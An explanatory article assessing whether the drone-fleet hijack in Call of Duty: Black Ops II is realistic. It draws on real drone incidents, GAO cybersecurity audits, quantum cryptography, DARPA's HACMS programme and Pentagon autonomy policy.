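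## Could a real military drone fleet be taken over in this way?

Two articles suggest that the hijack in *Black Ops II* could happen. The USNI Blog essay compares Cordis Die with Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of the Iranian armed forces that supports militias abroad. Its author points out that both have spread their influence across borders and developed their ability to attack computers. The author also notes that the Guards captured an American drone in 2011, concludes that Iran could break into US military systems and use American weapons against the United States, and calls the game's storyline "a probability".

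The essay's comparison between Cordis Die and Iran's Revolutionary Guards is loose. Cordis Die has two billion followers and a device that can break into anything. The essay puts the Guards at about 190,000 active personnel in 2020 and concedes that they lack Cordis Die's technology. It also claims that Iranian forces have hacked American drones "repeatedly with relative ease", but describes only the 2011 case, which American officials dispute. Even if Iran did everything it claimed, the essay does not explain how it would get from capturing one aircraft to commanding a fleet. Elkus's argument that governments must plan for what is probable, not merely possible, applies here.

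Military.com's *'Call of Duty: Black Ops II' Is Coming True in Weird Ways* is more cautious than its headline. It starts with a real coincidence between the game and the events of 2025, when China restricted exports of rare earth metals during a trade war. The author calls much of the rest fiction and says the other parallels "fall apart quickly under scrutiny". The trade war has no bearing on whether anyone could steal a drone fleet.

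### What the hijack requires

Menendez needs four things at the same time. He has to get into the network that commands the drones. His orders have to carry credentials, such as passwords or digital signatures, that the drones accept as genuine. Every type of drone has to take orders through the same control path, or he would have to repeat the break-in for each type. The Americans also have to lose their own access, or they could order the drones home.

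Hackers and military testers have achieved some of these separately, usually against a single aircraft or weapon. There is no public record of anyone achieving all four against a fleet.

### Four real incidents

In December 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that militants in Iraq had used cheap commercial software to watch live video from American Predator drones. They could do this because the drones sent the video unencrypted. The video might have warned them of an attack, but American officials said there was no evidence that the militants had interfered with any flight.

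In September 2011 the US Air Force detected malicious software at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, where crews fly drones over other continents. Wired, which first reported the infection in October, said the software recorded pilots' keystrokes. The Air Force replied that it was a common program for stealing login details, that it had infected a support network separate from the flight controls, and that the crews had never lost control of their aircraft. Stolen logins could be a step towards a hijack, but nobody is known to have used any.

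In December 2011 Iran displayed a largely intact RQ-170, an American stealth surveillance drone. Iranian media first reported that the country's forces had shot it down, then that they had taken control of it electronically. An Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that specialists had cut the drone's command link and spoofed its GPS, so that it landed in Iran as if at its own base. American officials blamed a malfunction. The USNI Blog essay treats the Iranian account as fact and cites Robert Densmore, a former US Navy electronic warfare specialist, who said that even combat-grade GPS can be manipulated. That makes Iran's account possible, but no published evidence settles what happened.

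The University of Texas test, in June 2012, is much better documented. At White Sands in New Mexico, Todd Humphreys and his team sent false satellite signals to a small civilian helicopter drone from about half a mile away. Its navigation system wrongly calculated that it was climbing, so the drone descended until a safety pilot took over. The drone relied on unencrypted civilian signals. Military receivers can use encrypted signals that are much harder to fake, so the result doesn't apply directly to an armed military drone.

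| Case | Entry to the command network | Orders accepted as genuine | One path to every drone | Owners locked out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator video, 2009 | No | No | No | No |
| Creech malware, 2011 | Only a support network | No | No | No |
| RQ-170 capture, 2011 | Not shown | Disputed, and at most false positions | No, one aircraft | Yes, for that aircraft |
| Texas test, 2012 | No | False positions only | No, one aircraft | No |

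Spoofing a drone's position is much less useful to a hijacker than sending it orders. Spoofing can send an aircraft off course or bring it down, and it might make a weapon aimed at map coordinates hit the wrong building. But Menendez sends his drones after the president's convoy, which he couldn't do with false positions alone.

### What military testers have done

The US military's own testers have gone further than any of these adversaries are known to have. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, reviewed their results in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018). The testers examined major weapons under development between 2012 and 2017, and nearly all had weaknesses that could wreck a mission. The testers often took full or partial control with fairly simple tools. One two-person team got into a weapon system in an hour and had full control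 within a day.

Several of the tests resemble scenes on Menendez's captured carrier. One team took over the operators' terminals, saw what the operators were seeing and could manipulate the system. Another kept rebooting a system to imitate an attack, but the operators did not suspect one because unexplained crashes were normal. In a third test, the operators noticed the intruders and tried to block them, but the intruders easily got around the block. One weapon was protected against remote attackers but not against insiders or people with physical access, so Menendez and Salazar might still have been able to take it over.

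These results make the theft of a single weapon system quite believable, but they don't show that anyone could take a fleet. GAO kept the weapons' names secret, so readers can't tell how many were drones. The testers also examined weapons that were still in development, and the military may have fixed some of the flaws before using the weapons. But one programme had corrected only one of the 20 weaknesses found in an earlier test, which is a reason to doubt that the military fixed them all. The auditors also thought the known flaws were probably a fraction of the total, because the military had not tested every programme and the tests did not imitate the most capable attackers.

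The audit is eight years old, but its findings may still matter because weapons take so long to build. Officials and experts told the auditors that the Pentagon had paid little attention to cybersecurity when buying weapons until around 2014. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), major programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a working capability, so some of the weapons arriving in 2026 were begun before then. Contractors have little reason to build in protection that their contracts don't require, but in a 2021 follow-up, GAO found that only the Air Force, of the four services it reviewed, had issued service-wide guidance on writing cybersecurity requirements into contracts.

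### Could a quantum computer do what Celerium does?

Celerium stands in for a quantum computer. A real one, if it were large enough, could break some kinds of encryption but not others.

A quantum computer could break older public-key cryptography, including the widely used RSA and elliptic-curve methods. Computers use this cryptography to agree on a secret key over an open connection and to sign messages so that the recipient can check who sent them. RSA is secure because ordinary computers can't find the prime factors of a very large number in any reasonable time, but in 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could find them quickly. In the closest real equivalent to what Menendez does, someone with such a machine could work out a commander's private signing key, then forge orders that a drone would accept or a software update that changed who controlled it.

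Symmetric encryption, in which both ends already share a secret key, is much more resistant to quantum attack. The best general quantum method for guessing a key, which Lov Grover published in 1996, reduces the number of steps to roughly the square root of the number of possible keys. For a 256-bit key, that means about 2<sup>128</sup> steps instead of 2<sup>256</sup>. A machine performing a trillion steps a second would need around ten billion billion years. A command link that used only keys of this length, loaded in advance, would therefore withstand this attack.

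A quantum computer also wouldn't connect Menendez to a network he can't reach, or give him a single way to control drones that have no shared control path.

The vulnerable methods also have replacements. In August 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published three standards designed to resist quantum computers, and the government aims to move its systems to such methods by 2035. Weapons may be slow to change. Officials from one programme told GAO they were supposed to install security fixes within 21 days, but that fully testing a fix could take months.

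### The danger of a single control system

The least realistic part of the hijack may be that one break-in captures the whole fleet. Suppose a military has 1,000 drones under one control system, and an enemy has a 10% chance of capturing that system. The expected loss is 100 drones, but the military would actually lose either none or all 1,000.

Now suppose that the military divides the drones equally among ten independent systems, each with the same 10% chance of capture. The expected loss is still 100 drones, but the chance of losing the whole fleet is 0.1<sup>10</sup>, or one in ten billion. Smaller losses become more common, however, because the chance of losing at least one system is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%. Most commanders would accept that, since losing one system still leaves them 900 drones to fight with.

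The one-in-ten-billion figure holds only if the systems are independent. If all ten use the same software, and there is a 1% chance that an enemy finds a flaw that gives access to every copy, the chance of losing the whole fleet is at least 1%, which is a hundred million times higher. Ten control rooms with the same software, supplier or passwords may be little safer than one.

Real American drones are controlled in different ways. A soldier steers the hand-thrown Raven with a portable controller, while crews fly the much larger Reaper from ground stations, often through satellites. A worm that took over the Reaper's satellites would not reach a Raven. But GAO found that weapons depend on outside systems for positioning and command, and that an attacker who gets into one system may be able to reach others through the networks connecting them. It also warned that connecting a secure new weapon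 to an insecure old one puts the new one at risk.

The Pentagon is bringing its drones under more central management. In July 2026, *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the creation of a single manager for uncrewed systems. In September he proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would put the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. The target date for the command to begin operating is 1 October 2027, according to a memo from the project's leaders that Vincent (2026) obtained for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

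Drones can come under a single headquarters without sharing a control system. The deadlines in the memo concern commanders, careers and legal powers, and Vincent doesn't mention a shared command link. Still, an organisation that buys drones for everyone has good reasons to want them to work together, and common control software would be a convenient way to achieve that. If the new command uses common software, it will have to work harder to keep a single flaw from reaching every drone.

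### Software that resists a break-in

The strongest evidence that engineers can protect an individual drone comes from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran to test formal methods. Programmers using these methods write software together with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification, and a computer checks the proof.

DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) describes the tests, which began with a hobbyist's quadcopter. Its software had no internal barriers, so an attacker who broke into one part could reach all of it. The researchers rewrote about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines of code and divided the software into sealed compartments. Professional hackers had been able to take over the original remotely, but they failed to take over the new version.

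The team then moved on to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Boeing's engineers were confident that nobody could hack it, but the hackers quickly got into its computers and from there into the flight controls. After the researchers rebuilt the software, the hackers spent six weeks trying to get in again and failed. DARPA next gave them access to the compartment that ran the camera, and they could not get out of it. They failed again while the helicopter was in the air with two test pilots on board.

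DARPA also let visitors to the hacker conference DEF CON attack the quadcopter. They could get into its camera software but not its controls, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The compartments stop a break-in from spreading through the aircraft, just as separate control systems stop one from spreading through a fleet.

HACMS protects against only part of Menendez's plan. A proof covers only the properties the programmers wrote down and the software they checked. It can't stop a trusted officer from handing over a signing key, and if the command network is insecure, a hijacker may not need to break into the drones themselves.

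The methods also require expertise that most programmers lack, and they cost more at the start. DARPA, which has an interest in promoting its own programme, claims that its tools could protect nearly all military systems. But in the same document, nine years after the 2016 demonstration, it acknowledges that the Pentagon's older systems and even its most advanced fighter aircraft and weapons still have vulnerabilities.

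### The Pentagon's rules

Eight days after *Black Ops II* came out, the Pentagon issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). The timing looks like a coincidence, since officials could hardly have drafted and approved the policy in a week. The directive covered hijackings like Menendez's as well as malfunctions. It required weapons to be robust enough to minimise failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", and it listed enemy cyberattacks among the possible causes of failure.

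It also had a rule for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets a person has chosen. If one lost contact with its operators, it was not allowed to choose targets itself. This rule would have been little help against Menendez, who keeps the command link working and gives the orders.

The Department of Defense replaced the directive in January 2023. The new version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), changed the phrase about losing control to "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system" and dropped the rule about lost communications. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic criticised the removal of several references to "loss of control" and noted that American diplomats had repeatedly objected to the word "control" in international talks.

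The change matters less for a hijacked drone than it might seem, because "interfering" covers a takeover as well as lesser attacks such as jamming. As Human Rights Watch (2023) noted, the new version keeps cyberattacks and spoofing on its list of causes of failure. The new version also requires repeated cybersecurity tests, which the 2012 text did not spell out. A bigger gap in both versions is that they deal with weapons one system at a time. Neither requires different types of drone to have separate control systems, so a fleet could pass every review and still have a shared point of failure. The directive also excludes unarmed aircraft, such as the RQ-170.

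In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would make the directive's review process a legal requirement, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would also require autonomous weapons to have a way for people to stop them, a fail-safe for taking manual control, and records of how they selected targets. The fail-safe would help against a hijacker only if it worked without the network the hijacker had captured.

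The draft also assigns the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office to check that these weapons work against adversaries who adapt. In the same year's budget request, the Pentagon proposed cutting that office's funding by two-thirds.
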